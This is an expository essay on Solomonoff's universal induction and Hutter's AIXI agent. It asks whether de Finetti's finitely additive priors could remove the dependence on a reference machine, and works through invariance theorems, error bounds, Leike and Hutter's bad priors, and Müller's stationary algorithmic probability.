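# Finitely additive priors and the choice of reference machine in universal induction

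## Universal priors, reference machines and two rules of additivity

Universal induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is a mathematical theory of prediction whose hypotheses are all the programs that a computer could run. It initially gives shorter programs more weight. As data arrive, it discards programs whose output conflicts with them and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest. A program's length depends on the computer that runs it, so the weights do too, and the theory contains no rule for choosing the computer. The weights must also sum to one over infinitely many programs, so they cannot all be equal.

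That last restriction comes from an axiom of probability that the mathematician Bruno de Finetti rejected. Under his weaker axiom, belief can be spread evenly over infinitely many hypotheses. The question here is whether this freedom would remove universal induction's dependence on the choice of reference machine, both for prediction and for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent based on universal induction.

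### Programs as hypotheses

The basic task in universal induction is to give a probability for the next bit of a sequence, given the bits so far. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that classification, regression and concept learning can all be restated as sequence prediction. A hypothesis is any rule for generating bits that a Turing machine can follow. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer, with a fixed table of instructions and an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine once it has a description of that machine on its tape. Infinitely many machines are universal, because there are infinitely many ways to encode the descriptions.

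The reference machine is the universal machine whose programs serve as hypotheses and whose program lengths set the prior weights. It has to be a monotone machine: it reads input bits in one direction, writes output bits as it goes, and never takes an output bit back. A program p is minimal for a string x if the machine's output on p begins with x and no shorter opening segment of p is enough to produce x. Writing |p| for the length of p in bits, the universal prior of the reference machine U is

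M_U(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all minimal programs p for x on U.

M_U(x) is also the probability that U prints something beginning with x when its input bits are fair coin flips. The first |p| flips match a given program p with probability 2^(−|p|). No minimal program for x is a prefix of another, so these events are mutually exclusive and their probabilities sum to M_U(x).

Restricting the sum to minimal programs keeps it finite. There are 2^n strings of length n, so if every string counted as a program, each length would contribute a total weight of exactly 1 and the sum over all lengths would diverge, as *Zeta Distribution and Transfer Learning Problem* (2018) points out. In a prefix-free set, no member is an opening segment of another, and the total weight never exceeds 1.

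Hypotheses can be probabilistic. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, distinguish programs that compute a fixed output from what they call samplers, which read their own code and then use the remaining input as a source of randomness. Suppose some 20-bit code makes U copy the rest of its input to its output. For any string x of n bits, that code followed by x is a minimal program of 20 + n bits, which contributes 2^(−20) × 2^(−n) to M_U(x). The first factor is the prior weight of the fair-coin hypothesis, and the second is the probability of x under that hypothesis.

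### Mixtures and semimeasures

The same bookkeeping works for every hypothesis at once. Let each program on U open with a code c_i that names a monotone machine T_i, with the rest of the program serving as input to T_i. Collecting terms by their opening code gives

M_U(x) = Σ_i 2^(−|c_i|) ν_i(x),

where ν_i(x) is the probability that T_i, on random bits, prints something beginning with x. This is a universal mixture: a weighted sum of all the hypotheses in which each has positive weight. One can also start from the mixture and pick the weights directly. A common choice is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length of the shortest program that specifies ν on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe the two constructions as equivalent though not necessarily equal; for a given machine they agree up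 to a constant factor.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out a representation theorem on which the universal priors of all universal monotone machines form the same class as the mixtures with all computable weight functions. Choosing a machine is therefore equivalent to choosing a computable weight function, so specifying weights instead of a machine does not avoid the problem of choice.

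The ν_i are semimeasures, meaning that ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x) for every finite string x and ν is at most 1 on the empty string. An ordinary probability measure μ on bit sequences satisfies μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x), since some bit must follow x. This equality can fail for ν_i because T_i may print x and then run forever without printing again. For example, if a machine always prints a 1 and then prints nothing more on half of its possible inputs, ν(1) is 1 while ν(10) and ν(11) sum to one half.

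Universal induction uses semimeasures instead of proper measures because of an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, one can build a computable sequence on which it never converges, by computing its probabilities for the next bit at each step and appending a bit to which it gives probability one half or less. A mixture over all computable measures does learn every computable sequence, so it cannot be computable and falls outside the class it mixes. The wider class of semimeasures that a program can approximate from below contains its own universal mixtures, including M_U, and a program can list this class. No program computes the values of M_U exactly, but running more programs for longer yields better and better lower bounds.

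Researchers interpret the missing probability differently. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, discuss interpreting it as the chance that the history ends, which for an agent means "death". Sterkenburg regards semimeasures as primarily a formal necessity, and Leike and Hutter call their use a technical trick. The basic question about machines does not depend on which view is right.

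Prediction works by conditioning. After the data x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is

M_U(1 | x) = M_U(x1) / M_U(x).

Programs that fail to reproduce x drop out of the sum, and the rest keep their relative weights. The probabilities of 0 and 1 may sum to less than one. When a computable process generates the data, theorems bound the total error of these predictions.

### AIXI

AIXI adds actions. At each step t an agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. An environment ν gives probabilities for percepts in the light of the actions so far, and a policy π is a rule that picks the next action from the history. Let w(ν) be the weight of ν in a universal mixture over environments, and let γ_t be discount factors with a finite sum, so that infinitely many future rewards still have a finite value. AIXI is then the policy

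π_AIXI = argmax_π Σ_ν w(ν) · E_ν^π [γ_1 r_1 + γ_2 r_2 + …],

where E_ν^π is the expectation when π acts in ν. The policy must also be the best continuation from every later history, with the weights updated on what has happened by then. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use the same definition with geometric discounting, where each reward counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. If several actions tie for the maximum, AIXI may take any of them.

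AIXI is optimal only relative to its prior. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI does not achieve the highest reward in every environment, but no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior. AIXI's definition includes w, which comes from a reference machine, although Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, presented the agent as a theory without adjustable parameters.

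### Two machines that disagree

How much can the machine matter? A made-up pair shows it. Take two hypotheses about a bit sequence:

- A: every bit is 1.
- B: the first thousand bits are 1 and every later bit is 0.

Let W be any universal monotone machine. From W we build two machines, U and V, that output nothing on any input that does not begin with one of the listed programs.

| Program | Length in bits | Output on U | Output on V |
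|---|---|---|---|
| ten 0s | 10 | A | B |
| 01, then twenty-eight 0s | 30 | B | A |
| forty 1s, then a program p for W | 40 + length of p | whatever W prints on p | whatever W prints on p |

Both machines are universal, since each can do anything that W can do with programs forty bits longer. The shortest programs for A and B are 10 and 30 bits long on U, and 30 and 10 bits long on V. The odds of A against B are therefore 2^(−10) to 2^(−30), or 1,048,576 to one, on U, and the reverse on V.

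Suppose the data are a thousand 1s. Both hypotheses fit perfectly, so the odds between them don't change. All the programs that run through W have a combined weight of at most 2^(−40), too little to affect the predictions much. U therefore gives a probability above 0.999999 that the next bit is 1, and V gives a probability above 0.999999 that it is 0, even though both are universal predictors and have the same data.

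Whichever hypothesis survives the next bit outweighs everything else left on either machine by at least 1,024 to one, so the two predictors mostly agree from then on. But the choice of a thousand was arbitrary, and a million would have worked as well. The lengths were arbitrary too. Sterkenburg notes that for any fixed string, the ratio between the probabilities that two universal priors assign to it "can be literally anything", depending on the two machines chosen.

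One could object that nobody would build V, and Rathmanner and Hutter argue along these lines. They grant that for any string, however complex, some universal machine has a program of length 1 for it. But they reply that such a machine would be absurdly biased, and that a reference machine should be natural, meaning free of extreme built-in biases. They concede that "natural" has no rigorous definition, and suggest treating the problem as a choice of encoding scheme for Turing machines, because people may find it easier to agree on a natural code than on a natural machine. That may well be true, but we would still have to choose a code.

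### Finite and countable additivity

*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) derives the universal prior from indifference over the code words of a given reference machine, which is equivalent to generating programs by fair coin flips. Coin flips give two programs the same probability only if they have the same length, and the machine determines the lengths. One could try to remove the dependence on length by giving every program the same probability, but this conflicts with the axioms of probability.

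Two versions of the addition rule are in play. Finite additivity requires that when finitely many events exclude one another, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. It requires nothing of infinite collections. Countable additivity extends the rule to any infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events E_1, E_2, E_3, …:

P(E_1 or E_2 or E_3 or …) = P(E_1) + P(E_2) + P(E_3) + …

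Every countably additive probability is also finitely additive, but the converse fails. Countable additivity has been the standard rule since Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 book on the foundations of probability. Bingham (2010), in *Finite Additivity Versus Countable Additivity*, recounts how de Finetti campaigned against it from 1930 on. De Finetti held that probabilities are personal judgements, that every set should have a probability, and that probabilities need only be coherent. By this he meant that no finite set of bets at a person's own prices guarantees that person a loss. Coherence in this sense implies finite additivity but not countable additivity.

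Under countable additivity, no prior can be uniform over infinitely many programs. To prove this, list the programs as p_1, p_2, p_3, … and suppose that each has the same probability c.

1. If c is positive, take a whole number n larger than 1/c. The first n programs together have probability n × c, which is more than 1. That is impossible, so c must be 0.
2. If c is 0, countable additivity makes the probability of all the programs together 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 0. But some program or other is the right one, so the total must be 1. That is impossible too.

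Bingham gives the same argument in one line for the integers. Step 1 adds only finitely many terms, so it also holds under de Finetti's rule of finite additivity. Under either rule, a uniform prior over infinitely many programs gives each program probability zero. Only step 2 uses countable additivity, so anyone who rejects that axiom can accept the result of step 1 without contradiction.

A countably additive prior cannot give every program the same weight, because weights with a finite sum must shrink towards zero along any infinite list of the programs. The axiom of countable additivity does not determine which programs get more weight. In universal induction, that depends on the reference machine.

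Natural density is an example of a finitely additive even spread over the positive whole numbers. The density of a set is the limit, as n grows, of the share of the numbers from 1 to n that belong to the set. The even numbers have density 1/2, and the multiples of ten have density 1/10. A single number such as 7 has density 0, because it makes up 1/n of the first n numbers once n reaches 7, and 1/n goes to 0. Any finite set also has density 0, for the same reason. The set of all positive whole numbers has density 1.

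Densities add over finitely many sets that do not overlap. Even numbers have density 1/2 and numbers ending in 5 have density 1/10. No number is in both sets, so the numbers that are even or end in 5 have density 6/10. Addition can fail over infinitely many sets. The sets {1}, {2}, {3} and so on each have density 0, but together they contain all the positive integers, which have density 1.

Density is incomplete as a model of belief because some sets have no density. Exactly 1/9 of the numbers up to 99, 999 or 9,999 begin with the digit 1, but the share is a little over 5/9 for the numbers up to 199, 1,999 or 19,999. The share keeps oscillating as the range grows, so it has no limit. De Finetti wanted a probability for every set, and there are finitely additive probabilities that agree with density wherever it is defined and also cover the remaining sets. Many such probabilities exist, and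 they can disagree about sets like the numbers that begin with 1. Bingham cites work by Oliver Schirokauer and Joseph Kadane on these and other uniform distributions over the integers.

Programs are finite strings of bits, so one can number them, for instance by length and then alphabetically, and transfer such a probability from the numbers to the programs. The result is a diffuse prior, which gives each program probability zero and the set of all programs probability one. The ten-bit and thirty-bit programs in the table now both have probability zero, on U and on V. If finite additivity permits equal treatment of programs, does universal induction still need a reference machine?

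## The view that data make the choice of machine unimportant

Defenders of universal induction agree that it needs a reference machine but reply that the choice hardly matters with enough data. They keep countable additivity and accept unequal weights.

Defenders of this view have another reason, besides the axiom, to avoid weights of zero. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) illustrates it with ravens. Suppose an unknown fraction θ of ravens is black, and we spread belief evenly over the values of θ from 0 to 1. This prior is countably additive, but it gives each exact value of θ probability zero, including θ = 1. After n ravens, all black, the probability that the next k are black is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). This goes to 0 as k grows, so no number of black ravens can give the law "all ravens are black" a positive probability. If we instead put half of the prior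 on θ = 1 and spread the rest evenly, the law has probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n black ravens, or about 0.99 after a hundred. The universal prior puts positive weight on every computable value of θ, including 1.

### Simulating one machine on another

Let U and V be any two universal monotone machines. Since U is universal, some fixed string s makes it behave like V: on s followed by p, U prints whatever V prints on p. Let c be the length of s in bits, and feed U fair coin flips. With probability 2^(−c) the first c flips spell out s. From then on U behaves like V on random input, so its output begins with x with probability M_V(x). Therefore

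M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) M_V(x) for every string x.

This is the invariance theorem. The constant c depends on the two machines but not on x. Exchanging the machines gives M_U(x) ≤ 2^(c′) M_V(x), where c′ is the length of a string that makes V behave like U. The obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* credits Solomonoff with proving the theorem in his two-part paper on universal induction. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) calls his prior "in some sense universal", and the theorem gives one exact sense in which it is.

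The theorem bounds the ratio of the probabilities that the two machines give to a whole string. Taken alone, it allows their probabilities for the next bit to differ by a factor of up to 2^(c + c′) at any time. This could not keep happening, however, because a string's probability is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before it. If U gave every bit of some sequence twice the probability that V gave it, U's probability for the first million bits would be 2^1,000,000 times V's, but the theorem limits this ratio to 2^(c′).

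### A bound on the total error

Suppose that a computable probability measure μ generates the data. The data could be flips of a coin with a computable bias, for example, or a fixed sequence such as the binary digits of π. Let M be the universal mixture with weights 2^(−K(ν)), let x_<t be the bits before step t, and let E be the expectation under μ. In 1978 Solomonoff published a bound on M's total error, which follows in four steps from the positive weight that M gives μ.

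1. M(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x). Dropping the rest gives M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x) for every x.
2. Taking logarithms gives ln(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K(μ) ln 2 for every x that μ can produce. The same limit therefore holds for the average of the left side over strings of any length n.
3. Both μ(x) and M(x) are products of one-bit probabilities, apart from a starting factor of at most 1 in M(x). The logarithm turns products into sums, so the average is at least E[d_1] + … + E[d_n]. Here d_t is the sum, over both possible values b of the next bit, of μ(b | x_<t) ln(μ(b | x_<t)/M(b | x_<t)).
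4. Write p for the probability that μ gives to a 1 at step t, and q for the probability that M gives to it. Then d_t ≥ 2(p − q)². To check this when M's two probabilities sum to one, fix p and let q vary. The difference d_t − 2(p − q)² is 0 at q = p, and its slope in q is (q − p)(1/(q(1 − q)) − 4). The last factor is never negative, because q(1 − q) is at most 1/4. The difference therefore falls until q reaches p and rises afterwards, so it is never below 0. If M gives a 0 less than 1 − q, as a semimeasure may, d_t only gets larger.

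Together the steps give

Σ_t E[(M(1 | x_<t) − μ(1 | x_<t))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ).

Only step 1 uses the prior weight of μ. Hutter's proof measures error by a different distance, but its early inequalities likewise hold for any two semimeasures, and only the last one requires μ to have positive weight. If μ has weight w instead of 2^(−K(μ)), the right side becomes (1/2) ln(1/w), which is finite for every positive w and infinite when w is 0.

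For a source with K(μ) = 100 bits, the expected total squared error over an endless sequence is at most 34.7. A prediction that is wrong by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such predictions is below 3,500. On a machine that needs c more bits to specify μ, the bound on the total squared error rises by about 0.35 × c. For M_U itself, the bound holds up to an additive constant.

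Decisions based on M do nearly as well as decisions based on μ. Suppose each prediction incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and someone who knows μ has a total loss of L over a long run. Hutter proves that the square root of M's expected loss exceeds the square root of L by at most √(2 K(μ) ln 2). With K(μ) = 100 and L = 10,000, M's expected loss is at most about 12,500. He adds that no other prior with a short program gives a bound better by more than a constant, and that for most sources errors on the order of K(μ) are unavoidable.

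The only assumption about the source is that it is computable. Hutter also made only this assumption in his 2003 presentation of AIXI, but the error bound does not apply to an agent whose actions determine which data it sees.

### How long a twenty-bit difference lasts

A small change to the earlier example shows how quickly data can outweigh the difference between two machines. Hypothesis A, on which every bit is 1, still has a 10-bit program on U and a 30-bit program on V. Hypothesis C, a fair coin, replaces B, and its code is 30 bits long on U and 10 bits long on V. The prior odds on V are then about a million to one in favour of the coin.

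Suppose every bit is 1. Each 1 has probability 1 under A and 1/2 under C, so each observation doubles the odds of A against C.

| 1s observed | Odds of A against C on U | Odds of A against C on V | V's probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2^20 to 1 | 1 to 2^20 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2^30 to 1 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 2^40 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 2^50 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 | above 0.998 |

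Twenty observations cancel the twenty-bit difference, and after ten more, V gives A a probability close to 1. If the coin is the true source, U initially gives A the higher probability, but the first 0 rules A out. The first 0 takes two flips on average to appear, and the chance that it takes more than twenty is about one in a million.

Other pairs of hypotheses take longer to separate. When a coin lands on 1 in 51 per cent of flips, each flip gives on average about 0.0003 bits of evidence against a fair coin, so it takes about 69,000 flips to get 20 bits of evidence. The first thousand bits of data do not distinguish A from the original B.

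B also shows that the theorem limits the total error but not when errors occur. If A is true, V's confident mistake at bit 1,001 is well within that limit. Hutter says that the total bounds give no guarantee on the next prediction after a fixed number of observations.

He offers two partial remedies. The first is a bound on future errors that replaces K(μ) with the complexity of μ given the data so far. If a source repeats a single image of a million bits, the original bound allows on the order of a million errors, but after one viewing the new bound allows only a small number. The second remedy bounds the probability of error in single predictions on computable sequences. After n − 1 correct bits, M gives a wrong nth bit a probability of at most a constant times 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the complexity of the number n. K(n) is low for regular numbers such as 2^20, so M gives a higher probability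 to a run of 1s breaking there than at an irregular number of similar size. Both bounds contain constants that depend on the machine, and 1,000 is in effect a very simple number for V.

Hutter calls these constants reasonable for natural machines. He counts a length of 100 as reasonable, "maybe even" 2^30, but not 2^500. At 0.35 per bit, a difference of 100 bits between machines adds 35 to the error allowance, and a difference of 2^30 bits adds about 370 million. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest calling a machine natural if a short program can simulate it on some machine that everyone accepts. They admit that there is no consensus on such a machine and that choosing the most natural one for the purpose would be circular, but they answer that the exact choice has little practical impact.

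### Prior knowledge and short strings

Defenders of this view accept that the choice of machine matters when data are scarce. Hutter concedes that predictions for strings shorter than a typical simulation program "can be arbitrary". Rathmanner and Hutter also concede that, for a short string x and any finite continuation, one can choose a universal machine that predicts that continuation.

They advise against starting with a short string. Suppose we want to predict how x continues, and y records what we already know. We can give y to the reference machine as extra input when measuring the complexity of each hypothesis, which suits knowledge in the form of a partial theory. Or we can put y in front of x and predict the continuation of yx, which suits earlier observations. y could even contain all of science. An agent that has used universal induction since it was first switched on doesn't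 need this step, because its history already contains everything it has observed.

This is sensible advice, and it removes every bias that the added knowledge contradicts. V's preference for the coin, for example, would disappear if y contained thirty relevant 1s. But making y long is not enough to make the choice of machine unimportant. The disagreement between any two machines fixed in advance shrinks to zero as data from a computable source accumulate, but for any fixed body of knowledge, however large, there are universal machines that fit all of it and disagree about what comes next.

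Rathmanner and Hutter would answer that a machine can be built with a bias towards a complex string only if its designer already knew the string, so someone who chooses a machine before looking at the data could hardly introduce such a bias by accident. That seems right for complex strings, but V's designer didn't need to know the data in advance. The designer only had to favour a rule that changes after 1,000 steps, and that number is easy to specify. The defence therefore still depends on judging V to be unnatural.

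### Computable approximations and Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff prediction answer the problem of choosing a machine by pointing out that universal priors converge with more data. None of these priors is computable, and defenders answer that problem by appealing to computable approximations, which anyone who makes predictions in practice has to use. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the two answers conflict, because different approximations need not converge.

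Putnam's diagonal argument against computable predictors shows how two computable priors can continue to disagree however much data they are given. Let P be a computable probability measure, and let D be the computable sequence that Putnam's method constructs against it. P assigns the first n bits of D a probability of at most 2^(−n), so it assigns the whole of D probability zero. Now let Q be an equal mixture of P and a prior that assigns D probability 1. Q is also computable. If the data follow D, the probability that Q assigns to the next correct bit approaches 1, while the probability that P assigns to it never rises above one half.

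Such a pair of priors could come from two reference machines or from two ways of approximating the same one. Requiring all acceptable approximations to give probability zero to the same events would restore convergence. However, every computable prior gives some computable sequence probability zero, so the approximations would all have to exclude that sequence before seeing any data. Universal induction was supposed to avoid such assumptions. Defenders must therefore give up either guaranteed convergence or computability.

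I think the dilemma is sound as a point about guarantees, but it does not show that the approximations people actually use diverge on realistic data. Defenders also have several replies.

Defenders of this view can say that the uncomputable prior represents the agent's beliefs and that approximations are only used to estimate it. Neth accepts that this would avoid the dilemma, but doubts that a physical agent can hold an uncomputable prior.

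In a 2009 abstract, collected in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff wrote that the incomputability of his method "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction", though he also listed subjectivity among the method's properties. More computing time improves the estimate for any fixed string. But a predictor that raises its computing time on a computable schedule is itself a computable predictor, so it has its own diagonal sequence. A defender could reply that the obvious way to generate that sequence is to run the predictor at every step and then contradict it, which few natural sources are likely to do.

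The most practical reply is to use a smaller class of hypotheses. Rathmanner and Hutter describe context tree weighting, an algorithm that mixes over all prediction suffix trees up to a chosen depth, where each tree makes the probability of the next bit depend only on the last few bits. The number of trees grows doubly exponentially with the depth, but the algorithm computes the whole mixture efficiently and gives every tree positive weight. Two versions that differ only in those weights assign every string probabilities within a constant factor of each other, as two universal priors do. The argument from data then works for predictors that people can run, but only if some tree in the class describes the source.

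## The view that the choice of machine is a lasting assumption

The argument from data assumes that the data arrive regardless of the predictor's beliefs. For example, bit 1,001 reveals V's confident mistake as soon as it appears. But an agent's actions determine what it observes, and it may never take the action that would expose its error.

Leike and Hutter prove the main results about such agents. They show that the invariance theorem has no counterpart for AIXI by constructing universal priors under which AIXI behaves badly. These priors give positive weight to every environment in the class. They are also countably additive, so the results leave open how AIXI would behave under a finitely additive prior.

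### The indifference prior

The first construction needs an agent with a finite lifetime, whose discount factors are 0 after some step m. Suppose that each action is a single bit, and let U be a reference machine for environments: it takes a program and the agent's actions and prints percepts. Leike and Hutter build a second machine, U′, which reads the first m bits of its program as a key s and runs the rest, p, on U. Before passing on the agent's action at step t, U′ flips it if the tth bit of the key is 1. This operation is the exclusive or, written xor:

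U′(sp, a) = U(p, a xor s).

After step m, actions pass through unchanged. U′ is universal, since a key of m zeros makes it behave like U.

If m = 1, a program p that gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and nothing for action 0 becomes two programs of the same length on U′. Program 0p rewards action 1, and 1p rewards action 0. They have equal weight, so together they give the agent no reason to prefer either action.

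The same cancellation happens for every program and every m. Fix any sequence a of m actions. As s runs through all 2^m keys, a xor s also runs through all 2^m strings of m bits, each exactly once. The probability of the percepts e_1 … e_m is therefore

ξ′(e_1 … e_m) = Σ 2^(−m−|p|),

summed over all keys s and all minimal programs p on which U prints e_1 … e_m when it receives s as the actions. The agent's real actions do not appear in the sum. They have no effect on the percepts that matter to the agent, so all policies tie for the maximum, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. With more than two possible actions, addition modulo the number of actions does the work of xor.

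Leike and Hutter call U′ unnatural. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and its design depends on m, so the proof fails for an agent whose lifetime is longer than m steps. They compare the agent to a predictor facing a sequence whose shortest program is longer than m bits. The error bound does not rule out m errors on such a sequence. Defenders of universal induction already concede that the machine matters when data are scarce, and the lifetime of an agent with this prior ends before it has enough data.

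### The dogmatic prior

The second construction works for unlimited lifetimes too. Let π be any computable policy, such as "always take action 0", and let ξ be any universal mixture over environments. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that gives percepts the same probabilities as ξ for as long as the agent follows π. From the agent's first departure from π, ν pays a reward of 0 for ever, which they call going to hell. ν belongs to the class of environments, because ξ is itself in the class and π is computable. They then form a new mixture,

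ξ′ = (1/2) ν + (ε/2) ξ,

where ε is a small positive number such as 0.01. Every environment has positive weight in ξ and so also in ξ′, which makes ξ′ a universal mixture. Its weights add up to less than 1, as the definition allows.

Suppose the agent has followed π throughout a history h. By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of ν is

(1/2) ν(h) / ((1/2) ν(h) + (ε/2) ξ(h)).

While the agent follows π, ν(h) equals ξ(h), so the two cancel and the posterior weight of ν is 1/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, this weight is about 0.99 both before the first step and after a million steps. No percept can lower it, because ν and ξ give every percept the same probability until the agent deviates from π.

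Now compare the agent's options after h, with values scaled so that the highest possible reward at every step is worth 1.

1. Following π has the same value under ν as under ξ, and so the same value under ξ′.
2. Any other action is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ. The posterior weight of ξ is ε/(1 + ε), so under ξ′ the action is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

AIXI therefore follows π whenever π's value under ξ is above ε. Suppose that action 0 always gives a reward of 0.02 and action 1 would always give a reward of 1. Once the agent has learned the reward for action 0, following π has a value of about 0.02 under ξ. This is above ε = 0.01, so AIXI keeps taking action 0 and never learns the reward for action 1.

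Leike and Hutter describe a prediction task in which a policy π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for π does the same, which is worse than guessing at random. The prior has this effect only if the agent cares about later rewards. If AIXI values only the next reward, it succeeds at sequence prediction.

AIXI still learns from what it sees in these cases. Leike and Hutter cite a theorem by Hutter showing that, while AIXI follows its own policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value. Its errors concern actions it never takes, which the error bound for prediction does not cover.

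Leike and Hutter also count the dogmatic prior's machine as unnatural, but it is harder to exclude by the length of a simulation program. They estimate that simulating it on U takes K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) bits plus a constant, where K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on itself. For a simple policy and a round value of ε, that is not much more than a description of U. About log₂(1/ε) bits are enough to simulate U on the dogmatic machine, or ten for ε = 1/1,024. The indifference prior's machine, U′, does worse here because it needs m extra bits to simulate U. A defender could still reject the dogmatic machine because nobody has evidence for the threat built into it. But this relies on a judgement about which environments are plausible, and the universal prior was meant to supply that judgement.

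### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

Discounting makes distant rewards count for little, so AIXI can imitate a policy π almost perfectly by copying its first k steps for some large k. Only finitely many histories have that length, so one can choose an ε smaller than π's value after each one. Leike and Hutter conclude that for any computable policy there is a universal prior under which AIXI earns almost exactly as much as that policy in every environment.

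This undermines a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. A policy's score is its average value over all environments, weighted by the universal prior:

Υ(π) = Σ_ν w(ν) · (value of π in ν).

AIXI has the highest score if the measure and the agent use the same prior. If they use different priors, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest that any policy gets, because a dogmatic prior can make AIXI copy a policy that does almost as badly as possible. AIXI can also score badly if its own prior stays fixed and the measure's prior changes. For example, the measure's prior could put nearly all its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, while a policy with a different first action scores close to 1. With a suitable prior in the measure, even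 a policy of doing nothing gets arbitrarily close to the highest score.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This standard involves no weights, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets it. If some policy σ did at least as well as a policy π in every environment and better in at least one, the two would choose different actions after some history. But then σ would do worse than π in an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent chooses π's action and 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable because it needs only a finite history and one action.

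Both proofs use environments in which one action has permanent consequences. Leike and Hutter point out an exception for ergodic Markov decision processes, which have no such traps because an agent can always get from any state to any other. If the agent also looks further and further ahead as time passes, the Bayesian policy for this class approaches the best possible value, whatever the prior.

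### Adding exploration

Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts future reward has to start collecting reward early, when it knows little and relies heavily on its prior, so it never gathers the evidence that would correct the prior. The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior.

Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis contains such an agent, BayesExp. In every environment in the class, the gap between its value and the best possible value goes to zero when averaged over time. This property is called weak asymptotic optimality. BayesExp has it on every reference machine, whereas Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI lacks it. A stronger version requires the gap itself to go to zero, and Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no policy can achieve this in all computable environments.

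Leike and Hutter doubt that the weaker property is a good goal. It compares the agent at each step with the best it could still achieve from its present position, so an agent can satisfy it by falling into a trap, where every action is optimal because none makes any difference. BayesExp must also take exploratory actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Independence from the machine holds only in the long-run average, but discounting places nearly all the value in some finite initial period. To avoid disaster in that period, an agent must still rely on its prior about which actions are disastrous.

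### A probability for each machine

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to avoid choosing a machine by finding a natural set of weights for averaging over all of them. He starts with a random string s of a million bits, which has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000) on an ordinary machine U_nice. A second machine, U_bad, prints s when its program is a single 0, and behaves like U_nice on everything after an initial 1. U_bad is universal and gives s a probability of more than one half. U_bad needs one extra bit to simulate U_nice, but U_nice needs roughly a million to simulate U_bad. Müller's idea is that unnatural machines are hard to simulate, and that this difficulty could be used to set the weights.

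He turns the idea into a random walk. After reading one bit of input, a universal machine behaves like some other machine, and at least one of the two possible bits leads to a machine that is again universal. The walk moves from each universal machine to one reached in this way, choosing with equal probability when both bits lead to universal machines. If the walk settled into a stationary distribution, with a fixed long-run probability for each machine, machines that are hard to simulate would receive little weight, and the probabilities would not depend on where the walk began.

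But Müller proves that there is no stationary distribution. He constructs universal machines C_1, C_2, C_3, … such that C_i reads a block of i bits, turns into a fixed universal machine if they are all 0, and otherwise turns into C_(i+1). The chance of leaving the chain at stage i is 2^(−i). A walk that starts at C_1 therefore stays in the chain for ever with probability

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.289.

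He compares the chain to a computer virus, since each machine mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself. Because the walk may never return to its starting point, the probability that it is at any particular machine goes to zero, although it is always at some machine.

A second argument explains the failure better. Let σ be a computable relabelling of output strings, such as swapping all 0s and 1s. Applying σ to the outputs of a machine C gives another machine, σC. If C leads to D on some input bit, σC leads to σD on the same bit, so relabelling preserves the network of links. A stationary distribution would therefore have to give C and σC equal probability. Each universal machine has infinitely many relabelled versions, so each of them would have probability zero. By countable additivity, the probabilities of all the machines would then sum to zero instead of one. The same argument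 ruled out a uniform prior over programs.

Stationary distributions do exist for some smaller sets of machines. In one of Müller's examples, wherever a fixed string u appears in the input, the machine starts again as a chosen universal machine. The walk therefore keeps returning to one machine built from the chosen one, which gets a probability of at least 2^(−|u|), or one quarter if u has two bits. But someone has to choose u and the universal machine. Müller also shows that relabelling any set that works gives another that works equally well, so no single set is the natural one.

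Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, because there is always more than one way to encode things as strings. The states of a gas, for example, can be written with positions first or velocities first, and a state that is simple in one code may be less simple in the other. He argues for this general conclusion but does not prove it. The symmetry argument shows that countably additive weights cannot be equal for all relabelled machines. It doesn't rule out a good reason for preferring some labels to others, though nobody has yet found one that is generally accepted.

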